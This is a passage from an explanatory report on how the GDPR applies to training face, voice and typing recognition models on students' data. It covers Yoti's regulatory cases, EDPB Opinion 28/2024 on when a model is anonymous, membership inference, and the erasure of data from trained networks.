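With voices, more depends on the model's purpose. Under the ICO's guidance, a recording of a meeting is not biometric data, even if an employer can recognise a colleague's voice in it. It becomes the source of biometric data when software extracts vocal features that can identify the speaker. The same applies to a university's recordings of oral exams. If a supplier uses them, labelled by speaker, to train voice recognition, the two readings lead to different results, as they do for faces. If it uses them to train software that only transcribes speech, the model does not have to tell speakers apart, and the voices are not biometric data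 under Article 9 on either reading. The content may still be sensitive, for example if a student mentions an illness.

The line is less clear for keystroke timings. The ICO lists typing among the behavioural traits that can produce biometric data, but a log of when each key went down and up is already a measurement, unlike a photograph, which exists before any technical processing. The best place to draw the line seems to be where a program turns the log into a profile of one person's typing, because recognition depends on that profile.

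TeSLA's legal team did not regard typing patterns as sensitive, but Ortalda and colleagues cite research suggesting that behavioural data may carry greater privacy risks than other biometric data because it can reveal health conditions. A model that only distinguishes human typing from an automated script would fall outside Article 9 on either reading, because it does not identify anyone.

| Training data | Narrow reading | Broad reading | Similar training outside both readings |
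|---|---|---|---|
| Selfies labelled by student | Article 6 ground, such as consent or legitimate interests | Article 6 ground plus an Article 9 exception | A model that only detects whether a face is in the picture |
| Oral exam recordings labelled by speaker | Same | Same, once software extracts vocal features | A model that only transcribes speech |
| Keystroke timings labelled by typist | Same | Same, if the profiles can single out a typist | A model that only detects automated typing |

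On the broad reading, the exceptions for research and substantial public interest are also available in principle. The research exception would be harder to use for a company improving its own product than for a university. Ortalda and colleagues cite the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, for the view that research should mainly increase society's knowledge and wellbeing rather than serve private interests. They conclude that merely developing new commercial technology may not qualify.

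*Research, the GDPR, and Mega Biometric Training Datasets* (Jasserand, 2022) argues that even academic researchers cannot realistically obtain consent from everyone in a very large dataset, and that the GDPR makes it hard for them to collect faces from social media instead. Some companies have acknowledged that they might have to train outside the EU, on data that EU rules do not cover. A university can at least write to its own students to ask for consent. A university established in the EU could not avoid the GDPR by sending their pictures abroad, because the GDPR applies to it wherever the processing takes place.

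Even if the narrow reading is right and Article 9's general ban does not cover training, a member state could arguably restrict it. Article 9(4) lets member states add conditions for processing "biometric data" and, unlike the ban, does not mention the purpose of identification. A supplier with customers in several member states would therefore have to check the law in each of them before combining pictures of the customers' students in one training set.

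## Yoti: reusing users' and pupils' images to improve a model

Whichever reading of Article 9 is right, a company that already holds people's pictures must justify using them for something new. Yoti, a British company that has sold identity and age checks since 2014, asked parents for consent to train a model that estimates children's ages, and the UK's regulator, the ICO, advised it on the consent notices. But it relied on a pre-ticked consent box to use data from its identity app for research and development. Spain's AEPD fined the company over the box, and over how it used and stored the app's data.

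### Pictures from parents and from South African schools

Yoti's software estimates a person's age from a picture of their face. In November 2020 the company joined the ICO's sandbox, the advisory programme that Onfido had joined the year before. Yoti wanted the software to work for children aged 6 to 12, so that games and forums meant only for children could use it to check the ages of people joining.

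Under the original plan, Go Bubble, an education supplier that made virtual classroom software, would collect training images on Yoti's behalf, and the British Esports Association would try out the model on a tournament platform. The pandemic kept both from contributing, according to the ICO's exit report of April 2022, and in February 2021 Yoti began to look for images elsewhere.

One new source was a web portal where Yoti asked parents to upload a picture of their child, give the month and year of birth, and explicitly consent to Yoti using this data for training. Another was a network of schools in South Africa, which Yoti reached through Be In Touch, an organisation concerned with families' digital wellbeing. Yoti sent the pupils' parents or guardians a letter with privacy information and a written consent form.

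The ICO "did not advise on the data protection implications" of the South African route, and it neither approved nor opposed the collection. It did comment on Yoti's consent and privacy notices, mainly on how to make them easier for children to follow without losing legally required detail. It also had Yoti consider the risks of retraining the model on children's data, and Yoti revised its impact assessment to cover them.

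Parents may find it hard to refuse a request that reaches them through their child's school. In Skellefteå, guardians' signed consent was invalid because the pupils depended on the school that was monitoring them. Parents probably faced less pressure in Yoti's case, since an age model gives a school no information to use against a pupil. The pressure also depends heavily on whether teachers collected the forms and could see who had refused, which the ICO does not describe. The UK GDPR applied to Yoti wherever the children lived, because the company is established in the UK.

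Both routes had a clear advantage over reuse because Yoti asked for consent to training before it received the data. It therefore did not have to explain why pictures collected for a virtual classroom should be used for training.

In October 2021 Yoti reported that the new model was accurate to within 1.28 years for this age group and worked well across genders and skin tones. If that is an average error, it is less impressive than it sounds. If children's ages were spread evenly between their sixth and thirteenth birthdays, somebody who guessed nine and a half every time would be wrong by 1.75 years on average. But that person would know that every face belonged to a child in this range, whereas the software may also have to deal with teenagers and adults. The ICO doesn't say how many images came from either route, so it is impossible to tell how much the South African pupils' pictures contributed.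 Children's pictures with reliable ages are scarce, which helps to explain why Yoti looked for them in South Africa.

### Estimating an age and checking an identity

An age model learns from faces labelled with the correct age. Unlike a recognition model, it does not need several pictures of the same child or a label that shows which pictures belong together. In use, Yoti's age tool returns a number and does not keep the picture or any information about the person, while an identity check stores a template and compares later pictures with it.

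The ICO concluded that using the age tool does not involve special category data, because the tool sorts people by age without uniquely identifying them. It relied on Yoti's own account of how the software works. It assumed, without deciding, that the data was biometric, since the answer would have made little difference to Yoti's duties.

To reach this conclusion, the ICO had to correct its own guidance, which had told organisations to comply with Article 9 whenever they used biometrics to learn something about a person or treat them differently. An age check does both. The ICO changed the wording to say that such uses are "likely" to fall under Article 9, and told organisations to record their reasons and evidence in an impact assessment if they believe their use does not.

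This analysis covers the use of age estimation, although most of the project was about training. The same reasoning would place the training outside Article 9 more clearly than in Onfido's case, because the labels are ages rather than identities. A children's forum can use an estimated age to keep adults out, but an exam supplier's software has to establish which student is sitting the exam, so the reasoning is of little help to the supplier. In both cases a picture of an identifiable child remains personal data, and training on it still needs a legal basis and a limit on how long it is stored.

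### The Spanish resolution

Yoti's Digital ID app checks users' identity. A user adds an identity document and scans her face, and Yoti stores a template. When she changes her PIN or recovers her account, the app compares a new scan with that template. The AEPD began investigating in December 2023 and published its resolution, EXP202317887, on 10 March 2026. *Spain fines Yoti €950,000 over biometric data and consent failures*, an article on the digital marketing news site PPC Land, describes three separate breaches.

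| Fine | GDPR provision | What the AEPD objected to | Use or training |
|---|---|---|---|
| €500,000 | Article 9 | Processing face templates without a valid exception | Use |
| €200,000 | Article 7 | Consent to research and development through a box ticked in advance | Development, which can include training |
| €250,000 | Article 5(1)(e) | Keeping data longer than its purposes required | Mainly use, though some of the data is also useful for training |

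Yoti had argued that the face scan authenticates users but does not uniquely identify them. The AEPD, which had treated 1:1 comparison as sensitive processing since 2023, rejected this argument. According to PPC Land's *Yoti halts its Digital ID app in Spain on September 10* (2026), the agency saw particular negligence in Yoti's position. It also counted the involvement of minors against the company, because people under 18 make heavy use of a product that checks age.

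The British regulator (ICO) examined a tool that keeps nothing, while the Spanish regulator (AEPD) examined an app that stores a template and matches faces against it. In these two cases, they did not take different views of the same templates, contrary to what PPC Land suggests. They differ over training, where the ICO's advice to Onfido has no Spanish counterpart.

### A box ticked in advance

The smallest of the three fines is the most relevant to training. An identity app could give a developer unusually good data for training or testing both a recognition model and an age model. The portrait on a document and a new face scan are two pictures of the same person, often taken years apart, and the date of birth supplies a reliable age.

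Yoti asked users to consent to research and development but set the answer to yes by default. Article 4(11) of the GDPR requires consent to be given by a statement or clear affirmative act, and recital 32 rules out silence, inactivity and pre-ticked boxes. A user who leaves the default unchanged may be happy to help or may not have noticed the choice.

When a box is ticked in advance, nobody can tell afterwards which users agreed and which just left it ticked. If 95 of every 100 users leave the box ticked, and 20 of them would have ticked it themselves, the company cannot tell which 20 agreed. It would have to ask all 95 again and treat anyone who does not reply as having refused.

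The research process included data from users aged 13 to 18. Under Spain's 2018 data protection law, children can generally consent for themselves from age 14, so 13-year-olds would have needed a parent's consent even if the box had been left unticked by default. Older teenagers could consent in principle, but the default setting gave them no more choice than it gave adults.

Yoti chose consent as its legal basis, so the fine under Article 7 concerns whether that consent was valid. It leaves open whether another ground, such as legitimate interests, could have supported the research. Changing the ground afterwards would be difficult because Article 13 requires a controller to tell people its legal basis when it collects their data, and a company that has told users the decision is theirs cannot easily claim later that it never needed their agreement.

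### How long is too long?

The AEPD found that Yoti kept biometric templates for the life of an account, locations derived from IP addresses for five years, and images of documents flagged as fraudulent for up to two years. The GDPR's storage limitation principle ties each retention period to a purpose rather than a fixed number of months, so data may still be necessary for one purpose when it is overdue for deletion under another.

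Yoti can reasonably argue for keeping a template while somebody uses her account, since she may lose her phone at any time, but that argument no longer applies once she has abandoned the app. Yoti says that it cannot delete Spanish users' accounts for them, even if they ask, because its security design lets only the account holder do so. PPC Land points out that this design also leaves data in place until the user acts. Under Recital 39, the controller should set a deletion date or review the data periodically, and a design that prevents the company from doing this is hard to defend. A university would have the same problem if it left templates in place until graduates remembered to close their accounts.

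Deleting a Yoti account also requires a face scan, so a user who wants the company to stop processing her face must let it scan her face once more. Yoti's reason is that a thief with her phone could otherwise delete her account. Even so, the requirement is hard to reconcile with the rule that withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it.

Yoti's claim that it deletes the facial image immediately after processing was one of the points at issue, according to Biometric Update's *Spain's AEPD fines Yoti $1.1M for biometric data handling violations*. Prompt deletion reduces what a thief could steal, but biometric data stays in storage if the template computed from the image remains.

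Forged documents are the most obvious training material on the list. Once the app has rejected a document, the check is over, but a developer can still use the image to train the software to recognise future forgeries. That is a sensible aim, but it is a new purpose, with its own legal basis and time limit.

Some of the people in those images are not criminals. A forger may use a stranger's name or portrait, and software also flags genuine documents by mistake. Suppose 100 of every 10,000 documents are forged, and the software catches 90 of them but wrongly flags 1% of the genuine ones. It would flag 189 documents, 99 of which belong to honest users. A company that kept every flagged document for two years would then be keeping more genuine documents than forged ones.

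The same reasoning applies to liveness videos, the short recordings that software uses to check that a real person, not a photograph or a screen, is in front of the camera. The video has served its purpose once the software and any human reviewer have reached a decision. A developer would like to keep it because genuine videos and failed attacks can be used to train a better detector. But if possible usefulness were enough to justify keeping a video, the developer would never have to delete any, since they could always train another version of the model.

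Training can justify some storage if the controller defines the training it plans to do. It could keep a set of videos for one planned training run and the tests that follow, then delete them or give a specific reason for keeping a smaller set. A supplier that retrains every six months and keeps every video for two years can use the same video in four runs, and it should be able to explain why it still needs that video for the fourth.

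If the developer deletes its recordings of old attacks, it cannot check whether an update has made the software worse at stopping them. A small, restricted test set would still allow this check and would expose far fewer people than an archive of every recording.

### Yoti's reply and the appeal

Yoti has appealed to the Audiencia Nacional, Spain's National Court. On 15 April 2026 the AEPD confirmed that the fine was suspended during the appeal (Lauwereys and Brandstätter, 2026, *Digital wallet Yoti sees Spanish GDPR fine temporarily suspended*). Yoti's chief executive said the company did not have to consider halting its services in Spain for now.

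In September Yoti withdrew the app from Spanish app stores anyway. MLex's *Yoti pulls Spanish ID app after €950,000 fine over processing biometric data* (2026) reports the company's explanation that compliance would mean offering a way to authenticate without biometrics, which it considers less secure. Existing users can keep the version on their phones but get no updates, and Yoti hopes to bring the app back after the appeal. The AEPD had not yet forced the withdrawal, because the six months for carrying out its three corrective measures begin only when the resolution becomes final. In September the appeal was still pending, and the court had published no timetable for a hearing.

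Yoti now accepts that a stored face template is special category data and that consent to its use must be freely given. It argues that users' consent is free because it requires businesses that accept the app to offer a non-biometric option as well. But users have no alternative to the face scan inside the app. Yoti says a PIN, a password or a code sent by text message would protect users less well because they can share these with others. PPC Land notes that this list omits passkeys, cryptographic keys stored on a device, though people often unlock those with a face or fingerprint too.

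The AEPD requires a controller to choose the least intrusive of equally effective measures. It set out this test in February 2026 in a warning to Tools for Humanity, which scans irises. Yoti's case therefore depends heavily on whether a less intrusive measure is as effective as a face scan.

The court's answer could affect online exams. The Catalan authority accepted an exam hall or a live oral exam as an alternative to the face check, and its reasoning resembles Yoti's argument that people can avoid the app altogether. If the court requires an alternative inside the app, students could argue that they should be able to have a person check their identity for the same online exam. Universities might reply that an exam hall is a better substitute for an online exam than another company's identity check is for a locked account.

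The arguments that PPC Land and MLex report defend only the face scan, not the default consent or the storage periods. If Yoti won on Article 9, it would no longer face the largest fine, but its pre-ticked box would still not count as consent.

### When an exam supplier wants the recordings

If a supplier that checks faces in a university's online exams uses the recordings to train the next model for its own product, it becomes a controller, whatever the contract calls it. A clause permitting "product improvement" may show that the university agreed, but the university cannot consent on its students' behalf.

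The new purpose must be compatible with the original one under Article 6(4), unless the students give new consent or a suitable law allows the reuse. Even if the purposes are compatible, the supplier needs its own legal ground under Article 6. On the broad reading of Article 9, it also needs an exception under that article.

How compatible the purposes are depends on what the supplier wants to build.

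| Proposed reuse | Supplier's role | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Testing the threshold for this university, on its instructions | Processor | Close to the original purpose, so the university can probably allow it if it needs the recordings for this |
| Improving the exam product for all customers | Controller | Doubtful: the purposes are related, but the data is sensitive and the students depend on the university |
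| Training general face recognition to sell to banks or shops | Controller | Almost certainly incompatible without new consent |

Suppliers have the most room to argue in the middle row. A supplier could point out that future students will benefit from fewer wrongful refusals. It could also remove names, restrict access and delete the images after one training run, which would count in its favour. But a student who switches on her webcam for an exam does not expect her images to be used to train a model for other universities, and she cannot choose a different supplier for her exam.

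The compatibility test may rarely allow training on data from face checks. It is unavailable if the university collected the face data unlawfully. If the university relied on explicit consent, the student agreed to an identity check, and extending her consent to training would defeat the requirement that consent be specific. The test is more likely to allow training where a university lawfully filmed an exam without recognising faces, for example as part of its public task. Even then, the supplier would be adding face recognition that the university had not used.

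That leaves new consent as the safest route, but it is hard to time. A student feels least pressure if the supplier asks after the university has published her results. By then the selfies should often have been deleted, because the exam check no longer needs them. Keeping everyone's pictures for weeks to ask a few volunteers for permission would itself mean storing them for training. Asking before the exam solves the storage problem, but the student may worry that a refusal will count against her.

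A supplier can avoid both problems by recruiting volunteers separately and asking them for new pictures, much as Yoti did with its parents' portal. Each volunteer would know which company was asking and what it wanted to train, and would have to tick the box herself. The supplier would get fewer images, and none from real exam sessions.

If a supplier obtains recordings from the university, it also has to inform the students. Under Article 14, a controller that received data from somebody else generally has at most a month to tell people who it is, where it got their data and what it is doing with it. The law makes an exception where this would take disproportionate effort, but a supplier would struggle to rely on it when every student opens its software before an exam.

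Even with everyone's consent, the supplier would also need an impact assessment if the training is likely to create a high risk. In November 2025 the AEPD fined the Spanish airport operator AENA for inadequate assessments before it introduced face recognition. According to PPC Land, the decision established that valid consent does not excuse a missing assessment. The case concerned the use of face recognition, but Article 35 makes no exception for training. A supplier's assessment should state how many recordings it needs, which model they will train and when it will delete them. Without those details, neither the university nor an auditor can tell whether the supplier has kept the recordings too long.

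## EDPB Opinion 28/2024: what happens to a trained model when data must go

Deleting a student's recordings does not change a model that a supplier has already trained on them. Whether the supplier must also change or delete the model depends largely on whether the model contains personal data. EDPB Opinion 28/2024, which covers both training a model and using it afterwards, sets out a test for this. The test applies to all AI models, and its result for a face recognition model depends on which parts of the model the supplier keeps.

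### When a model counts as anonymous

According to the EDPB, a trained model that stores only weights and no pictures can still contain personal data, because weights can retain information about the people in the training data. A model is anonymous only if, for every one of those people, there is an insignificant likelihood that someone could extract their personal data directly from the model or obtain it through queries, intentionally or not.

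The assessment has to cover all the means that the supplier or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, given the cost, time and technology available. A model that anyone can download therefore needs stronger protection than one that only a few employees can access.

A supplier that claims its model is anonymous has to prove it. The EDPB expects records of who tested the model, which attacks they tried and what the results were, and notes that passing a test is evidence only that the model resists the attacks tested. If the records do not allow the data protection authority to confirm that the model is anonymous, the authority can find a breach of the accountability principle even if nobody has extracted personal data from the model.

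Some models can never count as anonymous, because their purpose is to reproduce data about the people they were trained on. The EDPB gives the example of a generative model tuned to imitate one person's voice. A face recognition network is instead meant to compute an embedding for any face it receives. During training, however, it has an extra layer that is close to a database of the people in the training set.

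### One vector for each student

Most current face networks learn by working out which person in the training set a picture shows. Deng, Guo and colleagues (2018), in *ArcFace*, introduced a widely used way to score their answers:

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p_i$$

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(a_i)}{\exp(a_i)+\sum_{j\neq y_i}\exp(s\cos\theta_j)}, \qquad a_i = s\cos(\theta_{y_i}+m)$$

- $L$ is the loss, the number that the training program tries to reduce by adjusting the weights.
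- $N$ is the number of pictures the program processes at once, and $i$ counts them.
- $j$ counts the people in the training set, and $y_i$ is the person shown in picture $i$.
- $\theta_j$ is the angle between two lists of 512 numbers, both scaled to length 1. One is $x_i$, the embedding of the picture. The other is $W_j$, a vector that the final layer holds for person $j$. $\theta_{y_i}$ is the angle to the correct person's vector.
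- $m$ is the margin, an extra angle of 0.5 radians (about 29°) that the program adds for the correct person only.
- $s$ is a scaling factor, set to 64, $\log$ is the natural logarithm, and $\exp$ is the exponential function, its inverse.

The program uses these to compute $a_i$, the correct person's score after the margin lowers it, and $p_i$, the probability that the network assigns to that person. Suppose a selfie lies 30° from its student's vector. Its score would be 64 × cos 30°, or about 55, without the margin. The margin makes the program treat the angle as 59°, which reduces the score to 33. The program therefore keeps pulling the student's pictures together even when the network already identifies her correctly.

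The same process moves each vector $W_j$ towards the middle of that person's embeddings. Deng and colleagues measured an angle of only about 14° between the vector and that middle. A template averaged from several enrolment pictures would lie in nearly the same place, so the vector works much like a template. Aggarwal, Zhou and Jain (2021) treat it as one in *FedFace*. Their system trains on people's phones without collecting the pictures. Each vector starts as the average of its owner's embeddings, and the server withholds it from other users because it could identify the owner.

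Anyone who has the network, its final layer and a new photograph of a student can run 1:N identification by searching that layer for the closest vector. Replacing the student's name with a code does not prevent this. A model file that includes the layer should therefore fail the EDPB's test for anonymity.

Suppliers normally remove the layer before they deploy a model, but they may keep a copy so that they can resume training later. For 3,000 students, the layer takes up about 6 megabytes, compared with 160 megabytes for one of the networks used by Deng and colleagues, so it is easy to overlook in a backup. A network trained by comparing sets of three photographs has no such layer.

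### What the rest of the network reveals

Removing the layer deletes the explicit vectors, but the remaining network may still reveal who was in the training set. Finding this out is called membership inference. Öztürk and Marcel (2026), in *Quantifying Training Membership Information in the Hyperspherical Embedding Geometry of Face Recognition*, trained 180 face networks from scratch and discarded the final layers. They ran several pictures of each person through a network and measured how tightly the embeddings clustered, since training pulls embeddings of the same person together.

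The researchers report the probability that a randomly chosen person from the training set scores higher than a randomly chosen outsider. Guessing would give 0.5. When they combined four measures, the probability was 0.99 or higher for networks trained on 1,000 or 10,000 people. It fell to between 0.85 and 0.92 for 50,000 people, and to between 0.68 and 0.80 for 100,000. Longer training made people in the training set easier to detect. The researchers call their figures a lower bound, because an attack that used the full embeddings could find more.

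A network trained from scratch on 3,000 students would therefore reveal nearly all of them to anyone with a few photographs of each. A supplier is more likely to adapt a network already trained on many other faces. Öztürk and Marcel did not test adapted networks, so it is unclear whether the students would be harder to detect among the other faces or easier to detect because they are a small group.

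Selfies taken on the same laptop in the same bedroom may also cluster tightly even if the model was never trained on them. Öztürk and Marcel found that comparing people in the training set with people outside it who were photographed in other poses or at lower quality made the membership signal look much stronger than it was. An auditor would need comparison pictures from students who used the same exam system but were not in the training set.

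Other attacks reveal which dataset a developer used. *Have I Seen You?* (2026) reports an attack on 11 face recognition models trained on artificial faces. The attack identified the artificial dataset every time, and in 54.5% of cases it also identified the real dataset used to train the program that generated the faces. This could help a regulator check a supplier's account of its training data, though it does not expose any individual.

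Reconstruction attacks try to recover the face itself. *DiffMI* (2025) describes an attack that produces realistic faces with the right identity, even against recognition models designed to resist such attacks, and suggests that any network good at matching faces may be inherently vulnerable. This is a reason to protect stored templates and the vectors in the final layer, but it does not show that a network retains its training pictures. In *From Head to Tail*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) try to reconstruct the training data by querying the model, without access to its weights. *Algorithms that remember* (Veale, Binns and Edwards, 2018) cites an early attack whose reconstructions let skilled online workers pick the right person from a line-up with 95% accuracy.

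The EDPB lists membership inference and reconstruction among the attacks a supplier should test for. Learning that a student was in the training set may reveal little more than her use of a particular company's exam software, but that is still information about her. A downloadable network trained only on a few thousand students would probably fail the test, while one trained on hundreds of thousands of people and kept on the supplier's servers has a reasonable chance of passing.

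The likelihood must be insignificant for each person, though, so average results are not enough. *Damnatio Memoriae* (Öztürk, Krivokuća Hahn et al., 2026) cites research showing that the usual membership tests miss vulnerable individuals whom a test tailored to each example would find.

### When the training was unlawful

If a supplier trained a model on exam selfies without a legal basis, the data protection authority can fine the supplier, temporarily restrict the processing, or order the supplier to erase the unlawfully processed part of the dataset. If that part cannot be separated from the rest, the authority may order the supplier to erase the whole dataset, the model or both. Such an order must be proportionate. According to the EDPB, relevant factors include the risk to the people concerned, the gravity of the breach, the amount of data, and whether a remedy such as retraining is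 feasible.

If a university turns out to have collected its pictures unlawfully, a supplier that recorded where each picture came from can remove that university's pictures and retrain the model. Without those records, the supplier risks having to delete the whole dataset and the model.

The effect on later use depends on who runs the model and whether it still contains personal data:

| Situation | Effect on later use |
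|---|---|
| The supplier runs its own model, which still contains personal data | The authority decides case by case. If the supplier relies on legitimate interests, the earlier breach counts against it. |
| A university runs the supplier's model, which still contains personal data | The university must have checked where the data came from and whether a regulator or court had found a breach. |
| The supplier made the model anonymous before anyone used it | The GDPR does not apply to the model itself, and the earlier breach does not make its use unlawful. It still applies to the faces the model checks. |

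The university's check should be more thorough where the model poses greater risks to the people in the training data. Under the AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must declare that it complies with data protection law, but the EDPB does not treat that declaration as conclusive. A university could hardly claim ignorance if a regulator had already published a decision against its supplier.

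In the last row of the table, a supplier that broke the law may be able to keep its product if it can prove that the model is anonymous. The authority can still impose corrective measures for the training itself. National law may go further. The EDPB cites an Italian provision that bars anyone from using data processed in breach of data protection rules.

### Withdrawing consent and erasing data

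Those three situations all begin with unlawful training. If a student gives valid consent and later withdraws it, the situation is different because the training was lawful when it took place.

Once a student withdraws consent, the supplier may not use her pictures in future training runs. Storage is also processing, so the supplier cannot rely on her old consent to keep them. Article 17 separately imposes a duty of erasure, which normally requires the supplier to delete her pictures, any stored embeddings and her vector in the final layer. If the rest of the network also contains personal data about her, storing or running it is processing too and needs a legal ground other than her withdrawn consent.

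The EDPB suggests leaving a reasonable period between collecting data and training on it, to give people time to exercise their rights. It proposes this for controllers that rely on legitimate interests, but the delay would also help those that rely on consent. If a student withdraws consent before training starts, the supplier only has to delete the student's files.

### Retraining from scratch

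The most reliable way to remove a student's influence from a model is to retrain it without her pictures. Zakharov (2025), in *Face Identity Unlearning for Retrieval via Embedding Dispersion*, calls this the gold standard but generally impractical for large models. The loss of accuracy should be negligible, because if the supplier has ten selfies from each of 3,000 students, one withdrawal removes only ten of 30,000 images.

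One student's right to erasure gives the supplier and the university a reason to store more data about the other students. To retrain the model without that student's pictures, the supplier must still have everyone else's, so a company that promptly deleted them after the first run cannot retrain. The university also needs new templates for all its students, which are easiest to make if it has kept their enrolment photographs.

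Retraining takes much less computing for a supplier that has adapted an existing network, because it can go back to the version saved before training on student pictures began and repeat only the adaptation. Zakharov ran all his experiments on a single graphics processor, including ten passes over the training part of a set of about 200,000 celebrity pictures, so a supplier should easily be able to adapt a network to 30,000 selfies.

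### Training in separate shards

A supplier can prepare for withdrawals by dividing the students into groups, called shards, and training a separate network on each group's pictures. The system combines the networks' results. When a student withdraws, the supplier retrains only the network trained on that student's pictures.

With 3,000 students in ten shards of 300, one withdrawal requires retraining one tenth of the system. If 100 randomly distributed students withdraw and the supplier handles their requests together, it will almost certainly have to retrain all ten shards, so sharding saves no retraining. The chance that even one shard is unaffected is about 0.02%. Even ten withdrawals affect six or seven shards on average.

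Handling the 100 requests one at a time would be worse, because 100 retrainings of one tenth each add up to ten full training runs. The supplier also cannot wait indefinitely to collect more requests, because Article 17 requires erasure without undue delay and Article 12 normally gives a controller one month to tell the student what it has done. Grouping students by university instead of at random would help when a university ends its contract, but not when withdrawals are scattered across universities.

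Sharding also reduces accuracy, because each network sees fewer people. Öztürk and Marcel did not test a sharded system, but their results give a rough idea of the loss. They report the equal error rate, the error rate at the threshold where false acceptances and false rejections are equally common. On a benchmark balanced across four ethnic groups, it was about 17% for networks trained on 10,000 people and 34% for those trained on 1,000. Combining ten weak networks should recover some of the lost accuracy.

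Each student would need ten templates, one for each network. Small training sets also make membership inference easier, so a system designed to simplify erasure could leave the remaining students more exposed.

### Approximate unlearning

Approximate unlearning briefly adjusts a trained network instead of retraining it. *Machine Unlearning in Low-Dimensional Feature Subspace* (2026) tests this on a network that classifies 200 people, with more than 500 pictures of each. When one person had to be forgotten, several methods that could still use the other people's pictures performed as well as full retraining.

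However, a network that can no longer identify someone by name may still match pictures of her to each other. Zakharov tried to remove what a face recognition network had learned about ten people. One common method, training the network on false labels, reduced its accuracy in classifying them from 98% to zero. But when he searched a gallery for one of their faces, the closest match was still the right person 98% of the time, as before.

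His own method pushes each forgotten person's embeddings apart. It reduced that figure to about 66%, and performance on other people fell by less than two percentage points on his main measure of search quality. In a second test, with far more pictures of each forgotten person, performance on other people fell by almost 13 points.

Unlearning has two different goals in these experiments. One is to produce the network that would have resulted from training without the student's data. The other is to stop the network from recognising her. Retraining without her data achieves the first but not the second, because face networks can recognise people who were not in their training data. Öztürk and colleagues tested a network on 1,000 such people, and it correctly matched 91% of their picture pairs at a false match rate of 1 in 10,000.

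Some papers mix the two goals. *CURE* (2025) calls retraining from scratch the ideal benchmark, but also requires the network's embeddings of forgotten people to differ significantly from the original ones. When Öztürk and colleagues tested the method, the resulting network correctly identified only 14% of the people it was meant to keep recognising. Another method made the forgotten people easier to match than before.

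Their own most effective method stopped the network from matching the pictures used for the forgetting, but it still matched 11% of pairs of new pictures of the same people. The method also raised the false rejection rate for people the network was not asked to forget, from 1.2% to 4.8% when it forgot 1,000 others and to 17.5% when it forgot 5,000. In 3,000 genuine exam logins, these rates would mean 36, 144 and 525 wrongful refusals. An improved version of Zakharov's method kept the rate at about 2%, but forgot less thoroughly.

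The GDPR does not require a supplier to make a student unrecognisable, and she may not want it to, because if she withdraws only from training, she still has to pass the face check at her next exam. Methods for making her unrecognisable also need pictures of her, so the supplier would have to process her face again after she had asked it to stop.

### How to check that the data is gone

A student cannot tell from trying the face check whether the supplier has removed her data, because the system will probably recognise her either way. An auditor can examine the supplier's records or test the network.

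After full or partial retraining, the records should list the pictures used, the starting weights and the settings. The auditor can check that the student's code is missing and, in principle, repeat the run. These checks work only if the documented network is the one in use. Öztürk and colleagues cite research showing that a dishonest provider can pass current verification checks while keeping the information it claims to have removed. Deleting the student's pictures also removes evidence that an auditor might need.

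Approximate unlearning does not retrain the network without the student's data, so an auditor has no such run to inspect and has to test the network itself. The obvious test is membership inference, which estimates whether a person's data was used in training. If the supplier has deleted the student's pictures, the student would have to supply new ones. The test works best on networks trained on few people. With 100,000 people in the training set, it scores an outsider above a member in 20% to 32% of comparisons, which is far too often to settle one student's case.

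| Method | Accuracy cost | Evidence of removal |
|---|---|---|
| Full retraining | Negligible for a few withdrawals | Training records and, if possible, a repeat run |
| Shards | Potentially large, because each network sees fewer people | The same records for each affected shard |
| Approximate unlearning | From under 2 points to severe, depending on the method and the number of people forgotten | Tests on the network, which cannot prove removal |

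Unlearning can create new risks too. According to Öztürk and colleagues, some methods weaken the privacy of the people who remain in the training data. They also found that each method they tested left a recognisable trace in the network's scores. An attacker, as well as an auditor, could use this trace to confirm that a supplier had altered the network.

### Must the model change after a student withdraws?

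Veale and colleagues argue that when personal data must be erased, a model trained on it sometimes must be too. They compare a model from which training data can be reconstructed to pseudonymised data, which remains personal data because somebody can link it back to people using additional information. The rights to erasure and objection would then apply to the model as well as to the training set. They are cautious about how practical reconstruction attacks are, and in 2018 they knew of none outside research.

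Article 17 of the GDPR requires the erasure of personal data, and a trace left in a model is not personal data if nobody could reasonably connect it to a student. Zakharov goes further, writing that compliance involves eliminating the data's influence on the model's parameters, but the text of the regulation does not support this as a general rule.

Under Article 7, withdrawing consent does not affect the lawfulness of earlier processing. This supports the opposing view that a supplier may keep the weights of a model it trained while it had consent, but only if the model is anonymous. If it is not, the supplier is still processing the student's data every time it runs the model, and the lawfulness of the original training does not justify that.

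The other objection is that personal data can't practically be removed from trained models without considerable expense and environmental harm, as Biega and Finck (2021) note in *Reviving Purpose Limitation and Data Minimisation in Data-Driven Systems*. They defend data protection principles and present this as an obstacle to applying them. Article 17 has no general exception for expensive erasure, though a regulator has to consider feasibility before ordering a supplier to delete a model.

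The supplier can probably keep the weights of a large network unchanged if the final layer has been removed and it has evidence that the network is anonymous. It must still delete the student's pictures and her vector, including any backup copies, and leave her out of the next version. A small network trained mainly on students is much more likely to need retraining. These conclusions could change if legislators narrow the definition of personal data. The EU's data protection bodies urged them not to in February 2026, according to the EDPB's *Digital Omnibus* announcement.

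## Synthetic faces, federated learning and ready-made models: accuracy with less student data

A supplier that doesn't train on students' pictures never has to remove them from a model, but how much accuracy it loses depends on the alternative it chooses. It can use a ready-made network, recruit a small group of consenting volunteers, generate artificial faces, or leave the pictures on students' own devices and collect only changes to the model. The research on these methods concerns training and testing. Whichever method the supplier uses, the exam check still turns each student's face into a template, and the rules on use apply in full.

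### Ready-made networks

A supplier can download or license a network that somebody else has trained and use it unchanged to compute templates, so no student's picture enters a training set.

Wu, Singh and colleagues (*Vec2Face+ for Face Dataset Generation*, 2025) and Vidal, Biesseck and colleagues (*A Comparative Study on Synthetic Facial Data Generation Techniques for Face Recognition*, 2025) trained networks on different collections of faces and tested them on the same benchmarks. One of the hardest is IJB-B, whose pictures vary widely in pose, lighting and quality. Both teams set the threshold so that the network wrongly accepted 0.01% of impostor pairs. Networks trained on WebFace4M, which has 4 million pictures of about 206,000 people, then accepted about 95% of genuine pairs. Networks trained on CASIA-WebFace, which is an eighth of the size, accepted 83% in Vidal's experiments and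 79% in Wu's. In 3,000 genuine logins with pictures this difficult, a network trained on the larger set would wrongly refuse about 140, and one trained on the smaller set would wrongly refuse between 520 and 640.

Exam selfies should be easier than that, because students face their laptops. On LFW, an older and simpler benchmark, networks trained on either set classify more than 99% of pairs correctly.

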